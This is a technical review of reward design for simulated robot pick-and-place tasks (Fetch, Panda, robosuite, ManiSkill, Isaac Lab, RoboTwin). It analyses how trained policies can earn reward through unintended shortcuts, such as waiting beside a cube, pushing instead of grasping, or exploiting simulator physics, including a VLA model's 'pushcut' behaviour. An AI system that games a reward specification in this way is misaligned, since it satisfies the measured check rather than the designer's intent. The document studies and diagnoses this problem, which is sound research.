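Early in training, nearly all the goals that HER replays are on the table, so several later methods choose replay goals more selectively. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) includes both improved versions of HER listed in the table above in its related work.

Energy-based prioritization replays an episode more often if the arm transferred more energy to the object. This favours episodes in which the arm moved the block over those in which it missed. But, as Manela and Biess point out, the method doesn't distinguish between directions of movement. A hard shove can rank as high as a lift, although only the lift gives HER new positions in the air.

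Curriculum-guided HER selects which goals to replay, balancing closeness to the episode's real target against variety. When the target is high above the table, the closest position the block reached is often the highest one, so the method should make good use of a rare lift. When the target is on the table, the closeness criterion selects positions on the table. Manela and Biess object that the method compares each position only with that episode's target and may skip positions that would have been useful for other targets.

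Their own paper proposes two changes. The first is a filter that discards replayed steps in which the block was already at the replayed goal. Manela and Biess regard these steps as misleading. If the arm never touches the block during an episode, every replayed step is of this kind, and the critic may learn to assign high values to gripper movements that don't move the block. In the earlier example, where the arm knocked the block 12 cm to the right, the block came within the tolerance of the replayed goal at step 22. The filter would keep the first 22 replayed steps and discard the other 28.

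The second change scores each candidate goal for replay by how many real targets lie near it and favours the kinds of goal that the buffer still lacks. Manela and Biess tested both changes on three simulated tasks in which a hand or an arm had to pick up a ball and throw it at a target. Ordinary HER had a success rate close to zero on all three. The filter improved results on every task, and adding the second change improved them further. On the simplest task, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the replayed goals and the distribution Manela and Biess wanted fell from 2.03 with ordinary HER to 0.34 with the filter and 0.23 with both changes. The filter reduced the divergence largely by removing goals on the floor, where the ball had lain untouched.

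These methods were not tested on the Fetch tasks because the second change requires the object to start outside the target region. In FetchPickAndPlace, the block starts among the table targets, so its starting positions would receive some of the highest scores. A version with only high air targets would meet the requirement.

The filter might also have a drawback on the Fetch task. It discards the replayed steps after the block reaches its target, including those in which the arm holds the block in the air. Without that hold, the block would fall. This matters less for a pushed block, which stays on its target by itself. It is unclear whether losing these steps would noticeably harm a lifting policy, and the throwing tasks can't show this because the arm doesn't need to control a ball after it reaches its target.

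Tomar and colleagues tested their practice goals on a version with only air targets and a tolerance of 5 cm. The goals come from a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates goals and another scores how well they match a chosen distribution. A number α between 0 and 1 controls how far that distribution has shifted towards the real targets. The program raises α once the arm has reliably reached the current practice goals for several rounds of training.

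The arm learned this version, while the success rate of DDPG without HER stayed close to zero on all their tasks. They show the comparison with ordinary HER only as learning curves, without numerical success rates. They define the half-and-half version but report no comparison of ordinary HER on the two versions, which would have measured directly how much table targets help.

In another experiment, Tomar and colleagues rewarded the arm for getting the block to a target in the air only if the block had first passed over a marked spot on the table. Ordinary HER failed, and so did the practice goals alone. With the practice goals, the arm at first tried to carry the block straight to low targets, got no reward and began acting randomly. It learned the whole sequence when the spot was added as an intermediate goal, taken from demonstrations. This requirement restricts the block's path but not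 how the arm moves it, since the arm could still push the block to the spot and grasp it there.

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, the replayed goals are instructions that a vision-language model writes from videos of failed attempts. The model can also label an attempt as having accomplished nothing meaningful, which excludes accidental movements much as the filter excludes untouched boxes. In simulation, the method needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of training without relabelling. On a physical Franka arm, it raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the ordinary method.

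Those experiments did not use the Fetch task, but written instructions could distinguish pushing from grasping there. A position specifies only where the block ended up, whereas the model could label one attempt "push the block to the left" and another "pick up the block". Whether it would do so reliably depends on the model and on what the camera shows.

### The same task with a Panda arm

*panda-gym* (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021) rebuilds the task for the Franka Emika Panda, another arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. It keeps the 5 cm tolerance and the 50-step episodes but draws the targets from a lower space, with a 30 by 30 cm base and a height of 20 cm.

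DDPG with HER reached a median success rate of about 50% across 21 training runs after 1.6 million steps. If the targets are spread evenly from the block's resting height upwards, an arm that only pushes can reach those in the lowest 5 cm of the 20 cm range, or 25% of them. A 50% success rate would then mean that the arm also reached at least a third of the targets that require a lift. But if the program also put half of the targets on the table, as the Fetch version does, pushing alone could reach 62.5% of them, and an arm that never lifted anything could score 50%. Gallouédec and colleagues describe the target space but don't mention placing a separate share of targets on the table.

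Gallouédec and colleagues also trained for only a third as many steps as Plappert and colleagues, whose hyperparameters they used, so some of the arms may not have finished learning.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Source Reinforcement Learning Environments Implemented in MuJoCo with Franka Manipulator*, moved the Panda tasks to MuJoCo, the simulator that the Fetch tasks use. They call placing some targets on the floor a "trick" that helps training converge, and let users adjust the probability of such targets. They are a third team to endorse table targets, but they report no comparison of different probabilities that would measure the effect.

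Xu and colleagues' SAC policy reached a success rate close to 100% within 500,000 steps, as did one trained with truncated quantile critics, a variant of SAC that estimates a distribution of returns. Pushing alone could not produce such high scores unless nearly every target was on the floor. However, they changed much more than the training algorithm, including the friction and contact settings, which they adjusted because the Panda's finger pads are small. This may have made the block easier to hold. A learning curve can therefore also stall because the simulated grip slips too easily, which a different goal distribution wouldn't fix.

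In their version, an episode can also end before the time limit. If it ends as soon as the block reaches the target, the arm doesn't have to keep the block in the air, and a block tossed through the target would count as a success. The Fetch version always runs for 50 steps, and a block that flies past earns the higher reward only while it is within 5 cm of the target.

### Pushing when a grasp would also work

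Even a success rate of 100% doesn't show how the arm moves the block to a table target. The arm must have learned to lift the block to reach the high air targets, but it could still push the block whenever the target is on the table. Plappert et al., Tomar et al., Gallouédec et al. and Xu et al. all measure whether the block arrives. None reports how often a trained arm pushes when it could have grasped.

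For table targets, the arm might either push the block or grasp it. Pushing is often faster when the target is nearby, and if the arm learned to push first, nothing in training discourages it from continuing. But the same network handles both kinds of target, so once it has learned to grasp the block for air targets, it may do the same for table targets, particularly if the two methods take about equally long.

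Pushes could be counted in the existing environment, because the observations include the block's position and the displacement of each finger at every step. A block that rises clearly off the table on its way to a table target has almost certainly been gripped. The arm can also grip a block and drag it along the surface without lifting it, so the count should also use the finger displacements. If the policy keeps commanding the fingers to close and they stay one block's width apart, the block is between them.

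## robosuite: separate rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting

In the Fetch and Panda tasks, the arm gets no reward for lining up with the block or closing its fingers. The simulation toolkit robosuite, which dates from 2017 and runs on MuJoCo, can reward those steps separately. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the nine standard tasks of version 1.0. In Lift, the arm must raise a cube from a random place on a table to above a certain height. In PickPlace, a bin holds a milk carton, a loaf of bread, a cereal box and a can, and the arm must move each into its own compartment next to the bin. PickPlace also has easier versions with a single object, often the can.

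Both tasks offer a sparse reward and a dense, staged one. The staged reward has separate terms for reaching, grasping, lifting and, in PickPlace, bringing the object to its compartment. According to robosuite's documentation, the sparse reward is the default.

### Lift: the cube has to leave the table

The staged reward in Lift is the sum of three terms, which the simulator computes at every step:

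- Reaching earns between 0 and 1, rising as the gripper gets closer to the cube.
- Grasping earns 0.25 while the gripper holds the cube.
- Lifting earns 1 while the cube is above the required height.

A lifted cube therefore gives a total reward of 2.25. The sparse reward is also 2.25 for a lifted cube, and 0 otherwise. The simulator then divides the reward by 2.25, so the maximum per step is 1.

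| What the arm does | Reward before scaling | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Touches or pushes the cube | up to 1 | up to 44% |
| Holds the cube without lifting it | up to 1.25 | up to 56% |
| Lifts the cube | 2.25 | 100% |

Lift has a required height but no target position, so sliding the cube across the table never completes the task, whereas a push is enough in some easy episodes of FetchPickAndPlace. Tipping the cube doesn't help either, because balancing a 4 cm cube on one edge raises its centre by only about 0.8 cm. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), which built its own lifting task in robosuite, required 4 cm. An arm could toss the cube, but a cube that rises 10 cm past the required height stays above it for only about 0.3 seconds, or six steps at the default control rate. An arm that holds the cube up gets the full reward for the rest of the episode.

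Pushing isn't even the best way to earn the reaching term. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, that term is

1 − tanh(10d),

where d is the distance in metres between the centre of the gripper and the centre of the cube. A gripper that pushes the cube from behind, with its centre 3 cm away from the cube's, earns 0.71, or 32% of the maximum. A gripper that comes down over the cube with one finger on each side can bring d close to zero and earn nearly the full 44%. That is also the position from which it can grasp. The reaching term therefore favours getting ready to grasp over pushing, although it gives nothing for closing the fingers.

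### Waiting beside the cube

An arm can collect that 44% on every step without attempting a grasp. Zhu and colleagues used episodes of 500 steps with a maximum return of 500. In such an episode, an arm can earn up to 222 by keeping its gripper around the cube, up to 278 by holding the cube on the table, and nearly 500 by lifting it immediately. A learning curve for Lift that levels off near 220 may therefore come from an arm that has learned only to reach.

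Whether the arm gains by trying to grasp depends on what happens when it fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward is worth about 100 times its value per step, so before scaling, waiting is worth about 100 and holding the cube in the air about 225. If a failed grasp knocks the cube aside and the arm loses ten steps' worth of the reaching term, trying is worthwhile once about 7% of attempts succeed. If every failed grasp knocks the cube off the table for good, the threshold rises to 44%, so an arm that often fails may earn more by keeping still when the cube is near the edge.

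The grasping term helps because the arm gets an extra 0.25 as soon as it holds the cube, before lifting it. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* left this step out of its reward. A grasped block earned 1, the same as a gripper centred perfectly on a block it wasn't holding, and a lifted block earned 2.25. A well-placed arm therefore gained nothing by closing its fingers until it lifted the block. The paper's method, Dense2Sparse, later switches from the dense reward to a sparse one to cope with uncertainty in the environment. The switch would also stop rewarding the arm for waiting beside an unlifted block.

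By default, a robosuite episode runs for a fixed number of steps whether or not the arm succeeds. Stopping each episode at the first success would be harmless with the sparse reward, but with the staged reward it would favor policies that avoid success. An arm that lifted the cube at step 50 would earn at most about 64 before scaling, while one that held the cube just below the required height for 500 steps could earn 625. The best policy would be to grasp the cube and never lift it that high. PickPlace would have the same problem, because an arm could keep holding an object over its compartment instead of releasing it.

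### PickPlace: the largest term counts

PickPlace uses smaller rewards for the early stages, and the simulator takes the largest of the terms instead of adding them. For the version with one object, the documentation gives these values:

| What the arm does | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Reaches, touches or pushes the object | up to 0.1 |
| Grasps the object | 0.35 |
| Raises the object while holding it | 0.35 to 0.5, depending on height |
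| Brings the lifted object towards its compartment | 0.5 to 0.7, depending on closeness |
| Has placed the object in its compartment | 1 |

So an arm that only pushes an object around earns at most 10% of the maximum reward, compared with 44% in Lift. When the task uses all four objects, each placed object counts for a quarter of the total, so touching the first one earns at most 2.5%.

Waiting is therefore less attractive. Even if every failed grasp put the object permanently out of reach, an arm would gain by trying if more than one attempt in ten ended with the object in its compartment, ignoring the time needed to move it there. The lifting term also rises gradually with height, whereas the one in Lift jumps from 0 to 1, so an arm that raises a can by a few centimetres immediately gets a slightly higher reward.

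robosuite rewards the object's closeness to its compartment only through its hovering term, the last before success. The documentation describes this term as "nonzero only if object is lifted", and the lifting term requires a grasp. An arm that slides the can towards its compartment along the floor of the bin should therefore get no reward for the can's progress.

If the code dropped that condition and applied the hovering term to horizontal closeness alone, an arm that pushed the can halfway up the scale of closeness would earn 0.6, while an arm that grasped the can and held it at its starting point would earn between 0.35 and 0.5. Training would then favour the push. A smaller mistake would be to give an object on the floor only the 0.2 that separates the bottom and top of the hovering range. Pushing could then earn up to 0.2, twice as much as waiting beside the can but less than a grasp.

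The installed code may differ from the documentation, so anyone who relies on the condition should check it in their own version. This is easy because the function `staged_rewards()` returns the four terms separately. If a user slides an object towards its compartment with the gripper open, the fourth term should stay at zero.

Some robosuite users write their own rewards that require the arm to hold the object. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a picking task in which the arm must raise a block to a target position. The reward for bringing the block closer to the target applies only while the arm is grasping it. An arm that pushes the block therefore earns at most 0.2 per step before the block reaches the target, while an arm that holds the block 20 cm from the target earns about 0.72.

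### Bin walls as a barrier

An object counts as placed when it is in its correct compartment. The function that checks this, `not_in_bin`, takes only the object's position and the compartment's number, with no information about the gripper or the object's path. With the sparse reward, PickPlace therefore has much the same weakness as the Fetch tasks, because sliding a can into its compartment, if that were possible, would earn as much as carrying it there.

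In PickPlace, the arm can't slide an object into its compartment because the object starts inside a bin, and the bin's wall is in the way. The arm has to lift the object over the wall, but it can finish by letting go because the object belongs on the compartment's floor. In the 2017 Fetch task, Andrychowicz and colleagues instead made the arm lift the box off the table by putting the box's target in the air.

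The arm might get an object over the wall without grasping it, either by hitting it hard or by pressing it against the wall and dragging it upwards with a single finger. Either method would earn the full reward when the object arrived, although the staged terms for lifting and hovering would give nothing along the way. But both methods are much harder to do reliably than a push across an open table.

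A wall also prevents the accidental successes that an untrained Fetch arm can have when the target is on the table. In PickPlace, a random knock leaves the can in the same bin, so HER could replay only goals inside that bin until an object first crossed the wall. This may be one reason to offer a staged reward. Zhu and colleagues report no run without the walls, so we don't know how many arms would have pushed the objects across.

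The barrier matters most to researchers who train for speed. *SpeedAug* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make an existing policy faster, with a sparse reward for completing robosuite's lifting and can tasks. On an open table, training for speed with this reward would favour a push wherever a push is quicker. In these tasks, the height requirement and the wall still apply however fast the arm moves. In a physical version of the experiment, a human operator gave the reward when the robot placed an object in a box, and could have withheld it if the movement looked wrong.

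Judging success from camera images instead of the simulator's test doesn't necessarily add a check on how the can was moved. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) has a vision-language model judge attempts at the can task and automatically rewrites the model's instructions. The original instructions describe the task, while the rewritten ones tell the model to look at the final frame and accept the attempt only if the can sits stably in a compartment and the gripper is still and no longer touching it. These conditions exclude an attempt that ends with the arm still holding the can, but otherwise allow the can to have reached the compartment in any way. Taken literally, they would also allow the wrong compartment, since they no longer mention the can's corresponding compartment.

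### What the benchmark returns reveal

Zhu and colleagues tested SAC on all nine tasks, with five random seeds for each configuration. The policies received exact positions rather than camera images. SAC solved Lift, door opening, and two-arm peg insertion. It made slow progress on the other six tasks, including PickPlace. The team attributed this slow progress to the need for intelligent exploration over longer tasks.

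SAC's success on Lift shows that it could get past the point where an arm waits beside the cube. Policies that chose movements of the gripper in space learned faster than policies that set the speed of each joint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that controlling the gripper's movements speeds up exploration. It probably also makes a steady approach to the cube easier, although they didn't test grasping separately.

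For PickPlace, *Guided Imitation of Task and Motion Planning* (2021) reports that the official benchmark reached a return of about 50 out of a maximum of 500 with SAC on the can task. A return this low means that the arms rarely got far beyond reaching. Under the documented reward, an arm that kept its gripper exactly at the can for all 500 steps without grasping it would earn 0.1 × 500 = 50. We can't tell from the return alone whether the arms did this, because an arm that held the can for 143 steps and earned nothing otherwise would also score about 50, as would one that placed the can early in a tenth of the episodes and did nothing useful in the rest.

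*Guided Imitation of Task and Motion Planning* trained a policy to imitate a planner's output. On the can task, the policy reached an average return of 324 and succeeded in 98% of trials. The return alone doesn't establish success, because an arm could earn up to 350 by holding the can above its compartment throughout, without placing it. The method succeeded in 90% of trials with the cereal box and the milk carton, and in 88% with all four objects. These results show that an arm can learn the movement, but not that the staged reward would have taught it, because the planner had already supplied the grasps.

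The 2020 benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, and newer work often starts from demonstrations. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) uses a scripted planner to produce 400 demonstrations of the can task, 100 for each of four target regions. The demonstrations average about 151 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An evaluation episode ends when the simulator detects the can in the requested region, or after 400 steps. A policy that copies these demonstrations starts with a working way to carry the can, so it doesn't have to discover one by pushing the can around.

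### What robosuite arms did

There are few first-hand accounts of robosuite arms pushing objects. One is *Solving the Pick-and-Place Environment in Robosuite*, the write-up of a two-week course project by Enes1097 and TheOrzo, two students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They trained arms on PickPlace with the staged reward and camera images.

Their first attempts used DDPG, the algorithm from the Fetch experiments. Storing the images took so much memory that they drastically cut the camera's resolution, and the arm swung around without approaching any object. They then switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from recent attempts and doesn't need a large store of old ones. A Panda arm trained this way approached the objects but threw them around, and some passed through the corners of the bins at high speed. An IIWA arm, which has longer gripper jaws, knocked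 objects over less often but had trouble closing its jaws around them.

The most promising setup used a Sawyer arm with a smaller hand and more frequent control signals. Its approaches looked like attempts to grasp, but it seemed unable to settle on one object, so the students reduced the task to the milk carton alone. They also ran a 48-hour automated search over training settings, which completed 47 trials. They concluded that the arm could reach and touch objects but couldn't reliably grasp or lift them. It moved objects around until they passed through walls or fell out of the workspace.

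The arms pushed the objects without grasping them, but the contact looks more like a side effect of reaching too fast with an imprecise gripper than a learned way of delivering them. The students don't describe an arm steering an object towards its compartment, and doing so would have earned nothing under the documented reward. These arms also had very little training and only camera images to go by, so they are poor evidence of what a well-trained arm would do.

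The objects that passed through walls show that the barrier depends on the simulator's physics. A PickPlace arm could conceivably learn to ram a can through the wall into the right compartment and get the full reward, exploiting the physics as the 2017 Fetch arm exploited soft contacts. The students report no case of this.

In a Stanford course report, Kwan, Rose and a co-author found a similar gap between reaching and lifting. Their robosuite task gave an arm a written instruction to lift one of two blocks on a table. They compared policies that imitated demonstrations with a policy they trained further with SAC, using a reward that favoured lifting and penalized going for the wrong block. Over 50 test episodes, the SAC policy aligned with the instructed block 64% of the time but lifted it only 10% of the time. The imitation policies never lifted it. Revising the SAC training raised the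 figures to 74% and 30%. Many of the failures therefore came after the arm had chosen the right block, though it isn't clear from the percentages whether it then waited, pushed the block or closed its fingers on nothing.

An arm may stop short of a grasp because of faults in its environment rather than its reward. In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, the blogger eufrizz describes a simulated arm that hovered close to a cube instead of picking it up. eufrizz added a reward for closing the gripper near the cube, changed the weights of the reward terms and encouraged higher lifts. These changes turned out to be "red herrings", and the arm learned to pick up the cube only after eufrizz fixed faults in the environment.

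## ManiSkill and Isaac Lab: paying for transport only after a grasp or lift

robosuite's PickPlace rewards an object's closeness to its compartment only once the arm has lifted the object. Two other simulation toolkits apply the same idea to targets in open space. ManiSkill rewards closeness to the target only while the gripper holds the object. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, rewards it only while the object is above a minimum height.

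### PickCube: closeness counts while the gripper holds the cube

In ManiSkill's PickCube, an arm has 50 steps to bring a cube to within 2.5 cm of a target and come to rest. The reward in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* amounts to

r = [1 − tanh(5a)] + G + G × [1 − tanh(5b)] + P × [1 − tanh(5v)],

where a is the distance from the gripper to the cube, b the distance from the cube to the target, and v the overall speed of the arm's joints. G is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. P is 1 while the cube is within the tolerance. On success, the program replaces the whole sum with 5.

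The code multiplies only the term for closeness to the target by the grasp check, and a successful grasp also adds 1 to the reward. The reaching term and the term for keeping still don't depend on the grasp.

The grasp check is part of the robot's code, so it can differ between arms. For the Panda, both fingers must press on the cube with some minimum force, in roughly the direction expected of a grip. A hand that pushes the cube from behind normally fails this check. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) used a looser rule for its lifting task, counting a grasp as soon as both fingers touch the object.

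ManiSkill also passes the result of the check to the policy as an observation. According to a comment in the code, some people get the same information on physical robots by testing whether the gripper can close fully.

The simulator draws the horizontal positions of the cube and the target from the same square, which is 20 cm wide according to the task description. The target's height is the cube's resting height plus a random amount between 0 and 30 cm. The simulator has no separate random step that places some targets on the table, so a push can reach only those less than 2.5 cm above the resting height. These are about 8% of targets, compared with 56% in FetchPickAndPlace.

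For those low targets, the grasp condition doesn't rule out a push, because the success test checks only the cube's position and the arm's speed. An arm that pushes the cube into place and stops earns 5 per step, the same as one that carried it there. If the target is on the table 15 cm away, and we again assume that a push takes 10 steps and a grasp 20, half of them spent approaching the cube, the push still earns more over 50 steps, about 208 compared with about 185 for the grasp.

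### Isaac Lab: closeness counts above 4 cm

Isaac Lab's standard lifting task has no grasp check. NVIDIA's *RL Tasks* lists terms for reaching the object, lifting it and following the target. With the usual settings for the Franka arm, they add up to

r = [1 − tanh(a/0.1)] + 15L + 16L × [1 − tanh(b/0.3)] + 5L × [1 − tanh(b/0.05)],

where distances are in metres and L is 1 while the cube's centre is more than 4 cm high. The program also subtracts small penalties for jerky or fast movement. The last two terms both measure closeness to the target. One gives some guidance from far away, and the other becomes noticeable only within the last 10 cm or so.

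Targets in this task are between 25 and 50 cm high, so no push can succeed. The height condition here only stops the arm from earning partial credit for pushing the cube underneath the target.

Isaac Lab inherited the idea from its predecessor, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, which included a task in which an arm stacks one cube on another. The paper *Isaac Gym* (2021) gives the task's reward weights as 0.1 for reaching, 1.5 for lifting, 2 for alignment with the lower cube and 16 for a finished stack. The code printed in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) awards the alignment term only if the arm has lifted the upper cube.

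### A push and a lift at the same distance

Both tasks allow a target 15 cm to the side of the cube and 25 cm above its resting height. If the arm pushes the cube 15 cm along the table, until it is directly below the target, the cube ends up 25 cm from the target. If the arm instead grasps the cube and lifts it 5 cm straight up, the cube also ends up 25 cm from the target.

The table compares the reward per step, excluding movement penalties. It assumes that the pushing gripper's centre is 3 cm from the cube's centre and that the lifting gripper is centred on the cube.

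| Reward | Push | Lift | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| PickCube | 0.85 | 2.15 | 5 |
| PickCube, if closeness always counted | 1.00 | 2.15 | 5 |
| Isaac Lab | 0.71 | 21.1 | 37 |
| Isaac Lab, if closeness always counted | 5.8 | 21.1 | 37 |

The distance reward is the same for both arms. The lift earns about two and a half times as much as the push in PickCube, and about thirty times as much in Isaac Lab. Most of the difference comes from the bonuses for grasping and lifting. In both tasks, the lift would still earn more if closeness counted without a grasp or lift.

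Under the actual rewards, the pushing arm gets nothing for the cube's new position. It would earn the same 0.85 or 0.71 if it had pushed the cube 15 cm the wrong way.

### What the condition costs

A designer who rewards transport only after a grasp or lift is choosing the method for the arm. This rules out little in Isaac Lab, where the targets are high and the arm has to lift the cube anyway. It rules out more when many targets are on the table and a push would be enough. A similar condition can also prescribe pushing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cube-pushing task in which the cube's closeness to its goal is rewarded only once the gripper is near a set position behind the cube.

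The checks also only approximate what the designer wants. An arm that grips the cube and drags it along the table passes PickCube's grasp check, so it earns the closeness term without lifting anything. A height check rules out dragging but not tossing. A cube that rises 25 cm past Isaac Lab's threshold stays above it for about 0.45 seconds, or 22 steps. The lifting term alone then adds up to 330, more than the 250 an arm could earn by waiting beside the cube for a five-second episode. Holding the cube up earns far more reward than either, but an arm that hasn't learned to hold it could settle on tossing.

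Some designers therefore combine the two checks. In a similar task, documented in MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, the lifting term applies only when the cube is above 4 cm and within 5 cm of the hand. The cube's documented starting height is 5 cm, so the height check alone might pass before the arm touches anything.

An absolute threshold also has to suit the object. The centre of an upright cracker box is about 10 cm above the table, so a 4 cm threshold would count the box as lifted from the start. NVIDIA's documentation uses a cracker box as its example object, so a user could easily make this mistake.

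*GOTT* (2026), which trains multi-fingered robot hands, rewards raising the object above its starting position only while the hand is grasping. It also caps the lifting reward so that throwing the object higher earns nothing extra. Another term discourages the hand from sliding or turning the object while making contact, which *GOTT* reports was important for stable execution on physical robots. This term directly discourages pushing, which PickCube and Isaac Lab only leave unrewarded.

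The third drawback is that an arm that has not yet learned to grasp gets no information from the reward about where the target is. Its reward depends only on how close the gripper is to the cube, and it can get stuck at that stage. In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user had replaced the Franka arm in the lifting task with a different robot. The Franka learned the task, but the new arm would "only go close but not pick up".

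The reward isn't necessarily the cause of this. In another forum thread, *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, a user described training an arm on an older version of the task with two software libraries that implement the same algorithm. The arm completed the task with the first library, but with the second it reached the object and couldn't grasp it. Someone replied that after a fix to the reward function, only some libraries had received updated training settings. The user later reported that the arm learned to grasp with one version of the second library, but not with a newer version using the same parameters.

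Waiting beside the cube earns at most 20% of the maximum reward in PickCube and under 3% in Isaac Lab, compared with 44% in robosuite's Lift, so an arm that stops there has more likely failed to discover the grasp than learned to prefer waiting. The chip designer Arm's tutorial *Move from locomotion to interaction* warns that the robot may still fail to lift consistently after an initial run, and explains how to continue training from a saved model.

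### Grasp stages for vision-language-action models

Shi and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in February 2026 as *Beyond Imitation*, used grasp stages to train vision-language-action models, whereas other projects reward such models only for the outcome. They first trained the models to imitate demonstrations from a physical Panda arm and from simulation, then trained them with reinforcement learning in ManiSkill. During reinforcement learning, they kept training the models to imitate the physical demonstrations so that the models could still act on real camera images.

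In the pick-and-place task, the arm had to put an object in a bowl. For a model called π0.5, Shi and colleagues used a sparse reward with an extra stage:

- 0.2 at the moment the arm grasps the object
- 1 when the object is in the bowl
- −0.4 if the object leaves the bowl again
- 0 at all other times

The arm gets a 0.2 bonus for grasping, but it can be rewarded for transport without grasping. If it could push the object into the bowl, it would earn 1, compared with 1.2 for picking it up and placing it there. The bowl's rim probably does more to prevent pushing than the loss of the bonus does. If the program gave the bonus for every new grasp, an arm could earn as much by grasping and releasing the object five times as by placing it once.

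For the other model, OpenVLA, they used a dense reward, which the paper prints as

R = min{S, G × (1 + D(d₂)) + D(d₂)}, with D(d) = 1 − tanh(10d).

S is 1 when the arm has placed the object, G is 1 when it has grasped it, and d₂ is the distance from the object to the bowl. The formula is probably misprinted. Taking the minimum with S makes the reward zero until the object is in the bowl, so it wouldn't be dense. The text also defines d₁, the distance from the gripper to the object, but the formula never uses it. If the last d₂ should be d₁, and success overrides the sum instead of capping it, the reward is close to PickCube's. If the last d₂ is correct, the arm could also earn reward by pushing the object towards the bowl. Anyone reusing this reward should check the code.

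The models then attempted the task on the physical arm, in two sessions of 32 trials for each version. A trial counted only if the arm grasped the object and released it inside the bowl.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demonstrations only | 6.3% | 71.9% |
| Physical and simulated demonstrations | 23.4% | 68.8% |
| Both, then reinforcement learning in simulation | 57.8% | 81.3% |

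OpenVLA improves greatly, from 15 successes in 64 trials to 37. For π0.5, the best result is only six successes ahead of training on physical demonstrations alone, which could be chance. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the trials don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

These results show that reinforcement learning with grasp stages can improve a model already trained on examples of grasping. They don't show how much the grasp stages contributed, because Shi and colleagues report no run without them. The simulated demonstrations certainly mattered, since a model that started reinforcement learning without them still had a success rate close to zero after more than three million steps.

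### Counting successes by method

An evaluator can leave the reward unchanged and still find out how an arm moves the object. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) does something similar for household tasks, in which a simulated Fetch robot picks up and puts down objects and opens and closes drawers and fridges. A program reads the exact simulation state and turns each attempt into an ordered list of events. For picking, these include contact with the object, a grasp, a drop, success and excessive collisions.

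Shukla and colleagues then sort the lists into non-overlapping categories of success and failure that cover every case. One category of successful picks, for example, requires contact, a grasp and success, and excludes any attempt with a drop or collision forces totaling 5,000 newtons or more.

They built this system to select demonstrations and diagnose failures. It would work equally well for separating pushes from grasps in PickCube, whose evaluation function already returns the grasp check and the success test at every step. With the cube's height added to the log, an evaluator could sort successful episodes as follows:

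| Events before success | Likely method |
|---|---|
| No contact | None; the cube started at the target |
| Contact but no grasp | Push or hit |
| Grasp, but the cube never leaves the table | Drag |
| Grasp and lift, no drop | Pick-and-place |
| Grasp, then a drop | Throw, or a push after a failed grasp |

A list of events can still mislead, because an arm that pushes the cube for 14 cm and closes its fingers only for the last centimetre would count as dragging it. The evaluator could also record how far the cube travelled while the gripper held it. The log also depends on the accuracy of the grasp check. In the older simulator that Shukla and colleagues rebuilt, a "magical grasp" moved the nearest object within 15 cm to the gripper, so a grasp event there would not show what the fingers did.

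Isaac Lab's training log contains a rough version of this measurement, because it lists each reward term separately. Arm's tutorial recommends watching the lifting term and gives an example value of 11.3. Isaac Lab divides each term's total for an episode by the episode's maximum length in seconds, so with the standard weight of 15, the cubes were above the threshold about 75% of the time. The term is the same for a held cube and a tossed one, but an arm that only pushes would score zero.

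Event lists can also influence what a robot learns. Shukla and colleagues found that policies trained to imitate demonstrations selected for a particular behaviour tended to show that behaviour. A designer could therefore remove episodes that contain pushes from a set of successful ones before training on it, without changing the reward.

### Removing the condition

No published experiment seems to have removed the grasp condition from PickCube, or the height condition from Isaac Lab's task, and recorded whether the arm then pushes. The change is small; in PickCube, it means deleting one multiplication.

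Deleting the grasp or lift condition might not produce much pushing. For the target used above, pushing the cube underneath it would then raise the reward by only about 0.05 per step in PickCube and 1.1 in Isaac Lab, because the cube would already earn something for its starting position. Grasping would still add 1 in PickCube, and lifting would still add 15 in Isaac Lab. Pushing would earn more with a lower target, adding about 0.4 in PickCube if the target were only 5 cm up.

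Training can't favour grasping over pushing until the arm has found the grasp, though, and until then it would reinforce pushing. This might delay the grasp, because the arm could keep improving at pushing instead. It might also help the arm find the grasp sooner, as practice at pushing may do in the Fetch task.

A proper test would require removing the grasp bonus and the condition, both separately and together. The event lists would then show whether the arms pushed, dragged or lifted the cube, and when in training they first grasped it.

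## RoboTwin 2.0: models that were shown grasps and learned to push

Most of the arms described so far had to discover grasping by themselves, and pushing was easier to discover. Some models trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, learned to push during reinforcement learning even though they had already copied many grasps.

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; first version released September 2025) reports pushing in two kinds of task. In "move can pot", a can has to end up beside a pot. In "place A2B left" and "place A2B right", one object has to end up to the left or right of another. In the demonstrations, the robot grasps the object, moves it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can straight to its target, and in the A2B tasks it pushed the object into position. The paper calls this behaviour "pushcut",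 for a push-driven shortcut.

### From imitation to trial and error

The model was OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a language model with seven billion parameters. It receives an image from one camera, a written instruction and the current state of the arms. On RoboTwin, it returns 25 movements at once, and the robot carries out all of them before the model gets another image. Demonstrations of the can task average 151 steps, so the model gets only about six images in an attempt of that length.

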